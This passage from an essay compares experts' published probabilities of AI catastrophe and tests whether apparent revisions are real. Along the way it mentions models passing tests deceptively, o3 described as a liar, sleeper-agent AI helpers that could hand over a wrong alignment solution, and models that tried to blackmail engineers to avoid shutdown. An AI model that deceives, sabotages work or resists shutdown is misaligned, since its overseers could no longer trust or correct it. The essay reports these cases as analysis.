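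Aaronson's original argument for being calm doesn't settle the matter either, because he could hold to it and still give a high figure for the wide event. He argued against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Believers in the thesis worry about a superintelligence that knows all of moral philosophy and still cares only about making paperclips. Aaronson agreed that such a mind was possible but thought it would be unusual, because learning tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities. Even if he is right, people could still use AI to destroy themselves.

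Most of Aaronson's apparent increase, and possibly all of it, probably comes from the wider definition. He may well have become more worried, but these two answers can't show it.

### Smaller rises and different questions

Katja Grace, lead author on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, went from 7% in 2022 to 19% in 2023. AI Impacts lists the 7% as her probability that AI destroys the world. The 19% comes from her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?*, which was about extinction "or the like". It is her probability of a bad future caused by AI agents with bad goals controlling most of the thinking that gets done. The second question is probably wider, because a future could be bad in this way without the world being destroyed.

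The rise in Grace's figure isn't good evidence that she changed her mind, although a list with only names and percentages would show it nearly tripling in a year. That is a change of 1.14 in log-odds, which is larger than the smallest possible size of Carlsmith's revision.

In 2023, Andrew Critch put the chance of humanity not surviving the next 50 years at 80%. In November 2024, he said 85% on Liron Shapira's podcast. If both figures were for the same event and period, the change in log-odds is 0.35. Critch had said in 2023 that his figure would be above 90% without a major international effort to control how people use AI, so losing a little hope in regulation could alone explain the difference.

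Vitalik Buterin's change from about 10% to 12% is too small to interpret, since "around 0.1" could be rounded from anything between 5% and 15%. According to PauseAI's old note, his earlier figure was also only for an AI takeover. If his 12% in August 2025 covered other disasters too, his estimate for a takeover may have stayed the same or even fallen slightly.

### Hubinger's statement after Coxon's resignation

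Evan Hubinger is probably the best-known recent example of a worried researcher, but his famous figure isn't evidence of a rise. It became public because Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, published his resignation post on 8 September 2026. Scribner quotes a line from the post: "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to Axios, he meant a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He also wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and that he put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%.

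Hubinger spoke that day because of Coxon's resignation, but that doesn't mean he had become more worried that week. A single dated figure can't show whether his estimate rose or fell, and his words sound more like those of someone insisting on a belief he already held.

His figure of "over 10%" is a lower bound, so even an older estimate of 40% wouldn't prove that it had fallen. An older estimate would show a rise only if it were 10% or less and covered extinction within ten years, rather than, for example, AI takeover this century.

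His statement is stronger than it may look beside other people's percentages because it has a ten-year deadline. Axios also mentioned Dario Amodei's 25%, which is higher but covers outcomes that people could survive and has no stated deadline, so someone could easily agree with both.

Retellings have made Hubinger's figure harder to use. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, drops the "over" and reports that he was describing a future without proper safeguards and that current risks are low. Low current risks are compatible with his forecast, since nearly all of the danger could come from systems that don't exist yet. But he didn't state the condition about safeguards in the sentence where he gave the figure. If he had meant the figure to apply only without proper safeguards, his overall probability could have been well below 10%.

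In a column posted on his website on 22 October, Harford wrote that Hubinger had made the statement "a couple of weeks ago", although more than six weeks had passed. A reader relying on the column would date the figure to October and might mistake it for a second statement.

### Irving's conditional figure

Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a figure of 50% in October 2026, conditional on somebody creating artificial superintelligence. The figure reflects his own uncertainty.

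As with Hubinger, this single number can't show whether Irving became more or less worried. It also isn't his overall probability of doom, which would depend on how likely he thinks superintelligence is.

Without another figure from him based on the same assumption, readers can't tell whether he has changed his mind about how dangerous superintelligence is.

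## Worried researchers whose figures fell or stayed where they were

David Dalrymple, who spent years designing ways to contain dangerous AI, has probably revised his estimate more than any other worried researcher. It reportedly fell from above 70% to under 5% in four years. Others have lowered their estimates by less, or have kept roughly the same figure while changing their minds about when advanced AI will arrive.

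| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Same event and period? | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple | "The seventies" (2022, reported in 2026) | Under 5% (July 2026) | Probably, but with no deadline | Down by at least 3.79 |
| Nathan Young, blogger | 5% (before September 2025) | 1% (September 2025) | Unclear | Down by 1.65 if so |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | About 33% (March 2023) | About 20% (April 2025) | Roughly, but with no deadline | Down by 0.68 |
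| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% (2024) | About 70% (April 2025) | Unclear | None |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% (by March 2023) | 1–10% (2025) | Unclear | None shown |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.999999% (March 2024) | 99.9% (June 2024) | No | Down by 11.51 on paper |

### Dalrymple's fall to under 5%

Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, ran a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency, until 2026. He proposed treating powerful AI like uranium, on the assumption that nobody could trust it. People would keep it in a containment vessel and let out only products with a mathematical proof that they met their specification.

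In July 2026 Dalrymple said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* that his p(doom) was under 5%. The evidence for his earlier figure, "the seventies", is weaker. It comes from the episode's introduction, which Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote and which gives no quotation or source for the number. The direction of the change is much clearer, because Dalrymple has described it himself several times. In January 2026, in a LessWrong dialogue with tutor vals, he (as davidad) put the risk at 5–8% and called that unacceptable.

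He grew up assuming that very intelligent machines would also be wise. AlphaGo Zero changed his mind. The program learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, and it beat an earlier version that had studied human games. He reasoned that if a system could become that good without learning anything from people, another might become dangerous without picking up any human values.

From GPT-2 onwards he questioned each new language model to see whether models were becoming wise, and for years he thought they were not. In 2025 he thought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were heading in the right direction. He had feared that models would become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe while they were still clever but unwise. He now thinks they are leaving that stage at least a year before they become that powerful.

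Dalrymple bases his explanation on research on emergent misalignment, which found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start praising Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training one kind of behaviour shifts a model's whole character. In his account, human writing gives a model a slight inclination towards good. Rewarding the model for a virtue, as judged by a careful grader, pushes it further that way, but rewarding it only for passing tests pushes it the other way, because some ways of passing are deceptive. He thinks this is why OpenAI's o3 was "a pathological liar".

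Davidad expects companies to correct such mistakes because badly behaved products don't sell, though his host, Nathan Labenz, was less sure. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a dialogue with Alfour, davidad adds that the most efficient way to make a model good at strategy turns out to involve teaching it nearly all human concepts. He says this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

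Dalrymple divides what is left of his p(doom) into five dangers of about 1% each:

- He is wrong that AI systems tend towards wisdom.
- Solar farms outcompete agriculture for land, and people starve.
- Somebody uses AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon.
- A country attacks with military AI, wrongly believing that it has the advantage.
- Two powerful and violent coalitions of AI systems go to war.

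The 1% for being wrong about wisdom is remarkably low. If he still thinks doom would be 70% likely in that case, he must be about 98.6% sure of his theory, since 1% divided by 70% is 1.4%. If he were 90% sure, this item would be 7%, and his total would rise to about 11%. The theory rests partly on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, and partly on his own conversations with models. He admits that this experience is so informal that he "can't even transfer the evidence". Other people therefore have little reason to lower their own figures nearly as much.

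Labenz raised a practical objection. Bad behaviour may be getting rarer, but models are also doing longer tasks. In two years, he suggested, a model might do three months' work from one prompt, with a one-in-1,000 chance of actively working against the user. Dalrymple's answer was to have perhaps 20 AI systems work together and decide by majority vote. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of turning against the user and their failures were independent, the probability of at least 11 doing so at once would be about

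167,960 × 0.001¹¹ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²⁸

where 167,960 is the number of ways to choose 11 systems from 20. But 20 copies of one model might all fail for the same reason, and then the probability could be as high as one in 1,000 again. Dalrymple would use different models and give them different instructions, so the safety of his plan depends on how different they really are.

His figure also leaves out outcomes that other people would call doom. He gives a 20–30% chance to a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power. He is certain that biological humans will gradually lose their power to AI, probably within about a century, but doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Someone who expected the same future but considered that loss of power a catastrophe could give a p(doom) close to 100%.

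This narrow definition probably doesn't explain much of the fall. Dalrymple says he has expected humans to lose power for as long as he can remember. If he had counted that as doom in 2022, his figure would have been near 100%, not in the seventies. He may have counted dictatorships then but not now, but adding 20–30% to his current figure would still leave it far below 70%.

By Carlsmith's rule about future credences, someone at 70% should see at most a 32% chance of ever falling to 5%, because their estimated chance of survival would have to rise from 30% to 95%. A fall of this size is therefore surprising but quite possible for a consistent person. The fall surprised Vendrov, who wrote in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that Dalrymple understood these risks better than almost anyone and that his recent writing was "quite strange and under-discussed".

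### Two smaller falls

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a figure of about 33% in March 2023 and admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. In April 2025 he told Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he was "more like 20%", which roughly halved his odds from 1:2 to 1:4. Both figures concern whether humanity survives, and neither has a deadline, so they are easier to compare than most.

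In 2023, Alexander explained his 33% estimate on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that to kill everyone, an AI system would have to invent a superweapon in secret while people tried to stop it, which would take more intelligence than any human genius has had. Developers would presumably build less capable systems first. Millions of these, each as clever as Einstein, could work openly on alignment and on defences such as vaccines, with all the computing power and human help they needed. Alexander thought these systems' help would probably arrive before the superweapon.

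The plan's main weakness is that the AI helpers might be sleeper agents, systems that hide their real goals until they can safely act on them. They could hand over a solution to alignment that was convincing, easy to use and wrong. The plan's success therefore depends largely on whether people can check a solution they could never have found themselves, as schoolchildren can check that calculus works without being Newton. It also depends on how suddenly AI systems go from a jumble of habits to pursuing one goal consistently. Alexander expected this change to be gradual, which would give people time to learn from failures.

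His 2025 answer had much the same structure. He described a race between AI systems finding a way to align their successors and people losing control of those systems, and said he had no idea how either would progress. He also thought developers might get something like alignment by default.

He did say language models had made him more hopeful, because people had once expected AI to come from agents trained to win games. That can't easily explain a fall since 2023, when his argument already relied on GPT models having no coherent goals. He also thought companies were now turning language models into agents and bringing the old problems back.

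Alexander's view of how fast AI would advance should, if anything, have raised his figure. In 2023 he imagined genius-level AI in the 2030s and systems able to kill everyone in the 2040s. Two years later he helped write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI research becomes automated in 2027 and superintelligence may arrive in 2028. In the interview where he gave his p(doom), he separately put only a 20% chance on events moving that fast, but even that leaves the helpers less time. He was probably more optimistic about alignment by then, though the change is small enough that it may only reflect his mood that day.

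*My AI Vibes are Shifting* (Young, 2025) reports a fall in worry that one commenter described as going from 5% to 1%. In log-odds, that fall is more than twice as large as Alexander's, though it is only four percentage points. One of Young's reasons is that if several companies share the revenue from AI, each will find it harder to justify spending enormous sums on data centres for training stronger models. Even if he is right about the spending, he could be wrong about the risk, because a weaker incentive to build dangerous systems may only delay them.

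### Kokotajlo's dates and his probability

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, told Patel in the joint interview with Alexander that his p(doom) was "sort of infamously high, like 70%", the same figure he had given in 2024. Compilers cite this interview but list him at 70–80%, which could make his estimate appear to have risen by up to 0.54 in log-odds.

The two co-authors' figures differ partly because they count different outcomes. Kokotajlo explained his 70% by saying that the United States has to slow down enough to align its AI systems, but not so much that China takes the lead. He added that the people in charge then have to agree to share power, or the result is a dictatorship or an oligarchy. Alexander said that his 20% was "literally just p(doom) and not p(doom or oligarchy)", and that many of the futures in his other 80% were very bad.

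While his probability stayed the same, Kokotajlo's dates moved in both directions:

| When | What he expected |
|---|---|
| When he began writing *AI 2027* | A median date close to the one in the scenario |
| April 2025 | A somewhat later median |
| January 2026 | Autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034 |
| November 2026 | Fully automated AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

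His co-author Eli Lifland described the early slip in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) and said the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The median can be later than the most likely year because a long tail of later possibilities moves it back without making any single later year more likely than 2027.

The larger delay got more attention. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a leading doomsayer who was rethinking the timeline for humanity's end. But in his update, he didn't try to predict whether or when AI would destroy humanity. A later date lowers the probability of catastrophe before a given year, but it needn't change the probability that catastrophe ever happens.

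Later in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates closer again. The risk they implied by 2030, which had fallen when he pushed them back, therefore rose, even if he had never changed his mind about how dangerous the technology is.

Listeners can easily mistake a prediction that people will lose control to AI for a prediction that AI will kill them, as happened in a podcast discussion that November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied, "I don't think that we will probably all be dead in a couple years." He said that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI systems in that time unless AI companies slow down substantially.

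This differs from Patel's version in two ways. It assumes that companies don't slow down, and it is about losing control, which people might survive. With some invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that companies carry on at full speed. Suppose too that people lose control within a few years in 60% of those cases, but in only 10% of cases where companies slow down. The overall probability of losing control is then

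0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

If half of those takeovers killed everyone within the same few years, the probability of everyone being dead would be 20%. Someone with these beliefs could agree with everything Kokotajlo said and also have a p(doom) of 70%, once they added dictatorships and anything that might go wrong later.

Kokotajlo's denial is therefore not evidence that he has become less worried. He gave no new p(doom) with it. His published estimate stayed at about 70% until April 2025, and there is no comparable figure on record after that.

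Patel's other guest, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, also disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about dates. Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They also differed over how kindly future AI systems would treat people, regardless of timing.

### Figures that have barely moved

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over the following century, more than half of his total of 1 in 6. Compilers still list him at 10% and date the figure to October 2023, when ABC News published an article about the 1 in 6. *The Precipice Revisited*, his 2024 update, describes some changes that lower the risk and others that raise it. Language models learn from human writing, so they absorb a good deal about human values that the game-playing agents of a few years earlier lacked. But large companies had also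 begun racing one another to release new systems. These changes could easily offset each other, but an unchanged entry in a list doesn't show that Ord's estimate stayed the same.

There is no good evidence that Will MacAskill changed his estimate. Alexander's 2023 list gives MacAskill's figure as 3%, which is within the 1–10% range in a later table that cites a 2025 podcast interview. A search tool for podcast transcripts puts him at 10–20%, which would be a large rise, but it also puts Kokotajlo at around 20%, when his own words were "like 70%", so the tool is poor evidence.

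Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, gave a range of 10–90% in 2023. The ends of that range are 4.39 apart in log-odds, so his estimate could drop by as much as the minimum fall given for Dalrymple and still be within it.

Rohin Shah, who now works on safety at Google DeepMind, gave AI Impacts an estimate of about 10% in 2019, assuming no extra effort from people who focus on humanity's long-term future. A lower overall estimate today wouldn't necessarily mean that he had become more optimistic, because it would include the effect of that effort.

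### Near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been close to certain of doom since at least April 2022, when he published *Death with Dignity*. He argued that humanity was almost sure to fail but should still try to improve its chances. He proposed measuring progress by humanity's log-odds of survival, so that doubling a tiny chance counts as the same progress however tiny it is.

Yudkowsky objects to the term p(doom), and the figures given for him have usually come from other people. Astral Codex Ten put his estimate above 90% in 2023, and more recent lists put it above 95%. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't show that his estimate rose.

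In April 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, put the probability that a race to build AGI ends with humans losing control of Earth at above 90%. If he came to think that governments would stop the race, his overall estimate could fall a long way while this figure stayed the same. Andrew Critch's figures of 80% and 85% are lower, and small changes at that level are still fairly easy to measure.

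In March 2024, Roman Yampolskiy posted a probability of 99.999999%. Three months later he told Lex Fridman 99.9%, a fall of 11.51 in log-odds, which is three times the smallest fall that fits Dalrymple's figures. Taken literally, the change would have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. That is equivalent to nearly 17 independent pieces of good news in three months, each twice as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't.

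By Carlsmith's rule, he should also have thought in March that there was at most a one-in-100,000 chance his estimate would ever fall to 99.9%. Yet nothing suggests that he had changed his mind. Both numbers mean that he considers doom practically certain.

The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 99.9% was for the next hundred years, while his March post gave no deadline. Someone could consistently put the chance of getting through the century at one in 1,000 and the chance of avoiding doom forever at one in 100 million.

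Log-odds are a poor measure here because they give a lot of weight to extra nines, which a person may add only to sound emphatic. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, and each further nine adds about 2.3 more. That first step is three times the smallest change that fits Carlsmith's revision from 5% to over 10%, and someone who makes a revision like his has probably thought about it.

Percentage points can instead make a large difference look small. Yampolskiy's two figures differ by only 0.1 of a point, but among 8.2 billion people, a survival chance of one in 100 million means 82 expected survivors, and a chance of one in 1,000 means 8.2 million. That difference would matter enormously if he had measured the probabilities, but he almost certainly hadn't, so it is better to read both figures as "above 99%" and record no change.

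## Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the heads of AI companies

Journalists quote a few famous people's estimates far more often than anyone else's. When Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had echoed his position for years. All three had given numbers between 10% and 25%, but Amodei's was for things going badly, and Musk's usually appears without a definition of the outcome. Hinton's was for extinction, though he has given a similar number for other events.

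Neither these three nor Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have given two different figures that clearly concern the same event, period and assumptions. Hinton has answered the question so often that he needs a separate table. These are the main statements from the other five, none of which comes with a stated assumption:

| Person | Date | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
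| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | AI turns out catastrophic, including through misuse | Probably about a decade | About 20% |
| Elon Musk | By May 2025 | "Doom", undefined | None | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong at the scale of civilisation | None | 10–25% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Demis Hassabis | February 2024 | "Doom", undefined | None | Above zero |
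| Sam Altman | October 2025 | "Doom", undefined | None | Above zero |

### The events behind Hinton's 10–20%

Hinton left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI in interviews ever since. His number has hardly changed, but almost everything around it has:

| Date | Event | Period | Assumption or judgement | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Extinction | 30 years, according to compilers | No strong regulation, according to compilers | 10% |
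| By November 2024 | A good outcome for humanity | None | None | "Kinda 50-50" |
| June 2024 | Existential threat | None | His own reasoning | Over 50% |
| June 2024 | Existential threat | None | After weighing other people's opinions | 10–20% |
| December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | None | 10–20% |
| Spring 2025 | AI takeover | None | None | 10–20% |
| July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | None | 20% |
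| August 2025 | AI wipes out humanity | None | AI's growth goes unchecked | 10–20% |
| March 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None | Somebody develops superintelligence | 10–20% |
| August 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None | None | 10–20% |
| 9 September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None | 10%, as a reasonable guess |
| 21 October 2026 | AI "will destroy us" | None | None | 1%, in a headline |

In 2025, Hinton gave probabilities for three different events. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he agreed with Musk that there is a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". In July, he gave 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In August, he gave 10–20% for AI wiping out humanity, according to Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*.

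AI takeover and human extinction can be equally probable only if nearly every takeover kills everyone, or if enough extinctions happen without a takeover. If only a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, someone who puts takeover at 15% should put extinction through takeover below 4%. Hinton could still honestly answer "10 to 20%" to both questions, because that range includes both a 20% chance of takeover and a 10% chance of extinction.

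The assumptions also vary. In March 2026, Fortune described his 10–20% as the chance of AI wiping out humans after superintelligence is developed. If he gave superintelligence an 80% chance of ever arriving, a 15% chance of extinction after it arrived would be a 12% chance overall. Both figures are within his range, so he and the people quoting him could switch between the conditional and overall probabilities without noticing.

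His "kinda 50-50" chance of a good outcome, on PauseAI's list, is consistent with a 15% chance of extinction if the other 35% covers futures that are bad but survivable. It is one of his answers that look like sharp increases.

In December 2024, Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* reported that Hinton had warned of an increased chance of extinction within three decades. He gave a range of 10–20%, compared with 10% in 2023. If his actual estimate was the midpoint, 15%, it had risen by 0.46 in log-odds. But he had already given 10–20% in June, so the December interview wasn't evidence of a new change. He may never have raised his estimate, because the lower end of the range is the same as his 2023 figure.

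### Why his number can stay the same

Hinton partly explained his 10–20% estimate in June 2024, at a question-and-answer session hosted by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. The 10–20% was what he considered plausible after accounting for the opinions of everybody he knew.

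This is a big concession to other people. If he simply averages percentages, he can give his own reasoning at most 40% of the weight, because 0.4 × 50% is already 20% even if everyone else says zero. To reach 15% with colleagues who say 2%, he would have to give his own view a weight of about 27%:

0.27 × 50% + 0.73 × 2% ≈ 15%

If good news about alignment then lowered his own figure to 40%, while frightening news about AI's abilities raised his colleagues' to 6%, he would still say 15% using the same weights, even though everyone had changed their mind. Nobody knows how he weighs these opinions, or whether his independent impression is still above 50%.

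On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, Hinton said that the danger had once seemed 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. This account comes from 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news site's retelling of a Business Insider story. It isn't reliable on every detail, since it credits Jacob Coxon with Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within a decade. Hinton found 10% within a decade reasonable but added that nobody knew how to make such an estimate.

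His probability of catastrophe in the next decade has almost certainly risen since the time when he thought the danger was 30 years off. But expecting the danger sooner doesn't necessarily change his overall probability, and there is no good evidence that it has risen.

The evidence he cites has changed too. In July 2025 he pointed to language models that had tried, in tests, to blackmail engineers who were going to shut them down. By October 2026 he could cite events outside tests, telling the Guardian that people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to one another as science fiction, "And it's all happened" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). These events should have raised his estimate if they surprised him, but he had less reason to change it if he had expected them.

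He may also not mean the number as a measurement. He told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything specific and only meant that the risk was serious, since nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The same is true at 5% or 30%, so if that is all he means, he has little reason to update the figure often.

### The 1% headline

Eight days after the Guardian interview appeared, El País published an interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. Its headline quotes Hinton as saying, "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us." Taken at face value, the drop from 10% to 1% is by far the largest change in his record. It divides the odds by 11, which lowers the log-odds by 2.40.

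It is also hard to believe, because six weeks earlier Hinton had said on *Newsnight* it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. On the day the Guardian interview ran, he signed an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. In November he was still warning that "alien beings" could threaten mankind, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

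A headline is too short to include a deadline or a condition, and 1% for the next year would be consistent with 10% for the next decade. He may also have just guessed differently that day. He told CNN in August that people who give such estimates are reporting "their gut feeling", which can change between interviews. Either way, the 1% shouldn't count as a revision unless he repeats it and says what period and conditions it covers.

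### Bengio's optimism without a number

People who compile these estimates still list Bengio's figure of 20% from July 2023. The two inputs he gave for it multiply to more than 25%, so he would need at least one more factor, of less than 80%, to reach 20%. That factor might be the chance that an attack on humanity succeeds, but he may equally have rounded a rough feeling to a convenient number.

In 2025 and 2026 Bengio described himself as more optimistic, but there is no new figure on record to show how much his estimate changed. He could have become much more optimistic about safety and kept the same p(doom). If human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and a 40% chance of then causing a catastrophe, the overall probability was 20%. If he now considers its arrival 90% likely, he could lower the 40% to 22% and still get about 20%.

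His 20% includes misuse, so a technical breakthrough on misaligned AI could reduce only part of it. If misuse made up half of the total, a method that halved the danger from misaligned AI would lower his total to 15%.

Bengio signed the same containment letter as Hinton in October 2026. His signature suggests that he still considers the danger serious, but it doesn't show whether he puts the probability of catastrophe closer to 5% or 50%.

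### How Musk's range became 20%

Most of the variation in Musk's figure comes from how other people repeat it. Wikipedia lists it as 10–20%. In September 2025, Axios put it "as high as 20%", which omits the lower end, and a year later Scribner wrote "around 20%", which turns the top of the range into his estimate. Comparing the midpoint of the original range with Scribner's figure would show a rise of 0.35 in log-odds, even if Musk had said nothing new. That is as large as the gap between Andrew Critch's two figures.

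The event that Musk's figure refers to also depends on who is quoting him. In 2025 Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and in 2026 it placed his figure beside Hubinger's estimate of extinction. Hinton, however, was talking about takeover when he said he agreed with Musk. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Hinton's 10–20% already takes other people's opinions into account, possibly including Musk's.

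Musk's comments don't show a trend either. In July 2025, after his company xAI released its Grok-4 model, he said that AI would "most likely" be good, which is consistent with a p(doom) of 10%, 20% or 40%. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be good, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This describes how he feels about the risk, and his estimate of its size may not have changed.

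### Amodei's 25%

In 2023, Amodei gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong at the scale of human civilisation. In September 2025, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked him on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well".

The new figure of 25% was the upper end of his 2023 range of 10% to 25%, so he may already have believed it then. Axios reported that he had given 25% before, but he had given it only as the upper end. Comparing the new figure with the middle of the old range would suggest a rise from 17.5% to 25%, or 0.45 in log-odds.

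Amodei may also have been answering a broader question the second time. Axios defined the term in its article as the destruction of humanity, but wrote in its post about the interview, which Windows Central reproduced, that VandeHei had asked about AI ending "in disaster". Amodei's reply was vaguer than either. His two percentages add up to 100%, so if he meant them literally, any future that isn't wonderful would count as going really badly.

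Amodei's 25% estimate from 2025 could cover many different outcomes. He has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, but he did not say whether a rich country with mass unemployment belongs in the 25% or the 75%. If he thought civilisation-scale catastrophes had a probability of 15% and miserable but less severe futures had another 10%, he could answer 15% to the 2023 question and 25% to the 2025 one without having changed his views.

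His later warnings are stronger in tone but no easier to quantify. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay about what he called a "rite of passage" for humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises it as a warning that superhuman AI will cause civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. Because this claim is conditional, his overall probability depends on whether he expects them to do so. In September 2026, Axios' reporters were still using his figures from 2023 and 2025, so he probably hadn't given a newer one that attracted notice.

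### Altman, Hassabis and "not zero"

Compilers list Altman's and Hassabis's estimates as "above zero", which can't be the first point in a series. An estimate could rise from one in a million to 99%, a change of 18.4 in log-odds, and still be "above zero".

Hassabis added that the risk was worth researching very carefully. Like Altman's "big enough to take seriously", this implies little more than that the probability isn't negligible, since either a 1% or a 30% chance of losing everyone would deserve serious attention.

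Altman sounded worried in September 2026, when he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", as Scribner reports. He was describing how little anybody can predict about the technology. A person can become less certain about what will happen without raising their probability of the worst outcome, especially if it was already high.

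### Whether company interests shape the figures

Public beliefs about AI's dangers affect how much money these companies make. Critics have cited this to dismiss high estimates as advertising and low ones as denial.

Critics of the high figures argue that they help to market AI, because a product capable of ending the world sounds impressive and probably worth investing in. According to Axios, many people read Hubinger's post this way because it came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar accusation that week about fears of AI hacking. He said people were talking about cybersecurity so much because the industry was "getting ready to launch some products" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

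Warnings can also protect a company. After the listing, Kennedy joked that if the AI bubble burst, Anthropic's new investors could blame only themselves, because Amodei had warned them about everything from bioweapons to human extinction.

In a subtler version of the argument, a founder might stress the danger while the company needs donors and idealistic recruits, then play it down once it has products to sell. Altman's record fits this fairly well. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. Ten years later he said only that the risk was above zero. But ten years of working on the technology could also have changed his mind, and this theory doesn't explain why he was talking about unknown waters in 2026, when OpenAI had more to sell than ever.

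Financial interests can push estimates down as easily as up. Governments that took a 20% chance of extinction seriously would probably restrict AI development, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips. Huang has called extinction predictions irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, and he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Anyone who discounts Amodei's 25% because he sells AI should discount Huang's dismissal for the same reason. Huang doesn't deny every danger, though, and said in the Klein interview that AI laboratories that lack control of their systems shouldn't release them.

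As of 2024, Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's existence. This suggests that talk of extinction isn't good for business, since the heads of the largest technology companies would otherwise have the most reason to promote it. Hinton thinks executives say so little about the threat because they concentrate on short-term profits.

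The marketing theory is also hard to apply to people who have no AI company to promote. Hinton gave his figures after leaving Google, and Bengio was an academic when he gave his. Their figures are similar to Musk's and Amodei's. They may have other motives, such as reputation, but marketing isn't needed to explain why an informed person would say 20%. Hinton doesn't seem to regard Anthropic's warnings as a sales pitch, since Kennedy reports that he is pleased the company is giving them.

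Amodei replied in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that everyone assumes both the optimists and the doomers are exaggerating, and nobody asks, "what if they're right?" He has a point, because a financial interest is a good reason to give somebody's word less weight but isn't evidence that the danger is small. A reader who sets aside what Amodei and Huang say should think the danger roughly as likely as they did before hearing from either.

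A bias that stays constant matters less for measuring revisions than for judging the figures themselves. If an executive always doubles the odds when speaking publicly, a sincere 10% becomes a public 18%, and a sincere 20% becomes a public 33%. Both public figures overstate the executive's real estimate, but the change between them is 0.81 in log-odds, the same as the change between the sincere figures.

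A change in a person's interests is harder to account for, because its effect on their estimate can look like a change of mind. Anthropic was a young start-up when Amodei gave his range in 2023. By November 2026 it had shareholders who could lose a lot of money if he frightened its customers. His last public figure was more than a year old by then, so nobody can yet compare his estimates from before and after the listing.

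## Critics whose figures stay near zero

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. He and a few other critics have put the probability of catastrophe at or close to zero:

| Person | Date | Event and period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grady Booch | 2023 | "Doom", undefined | About 0% |
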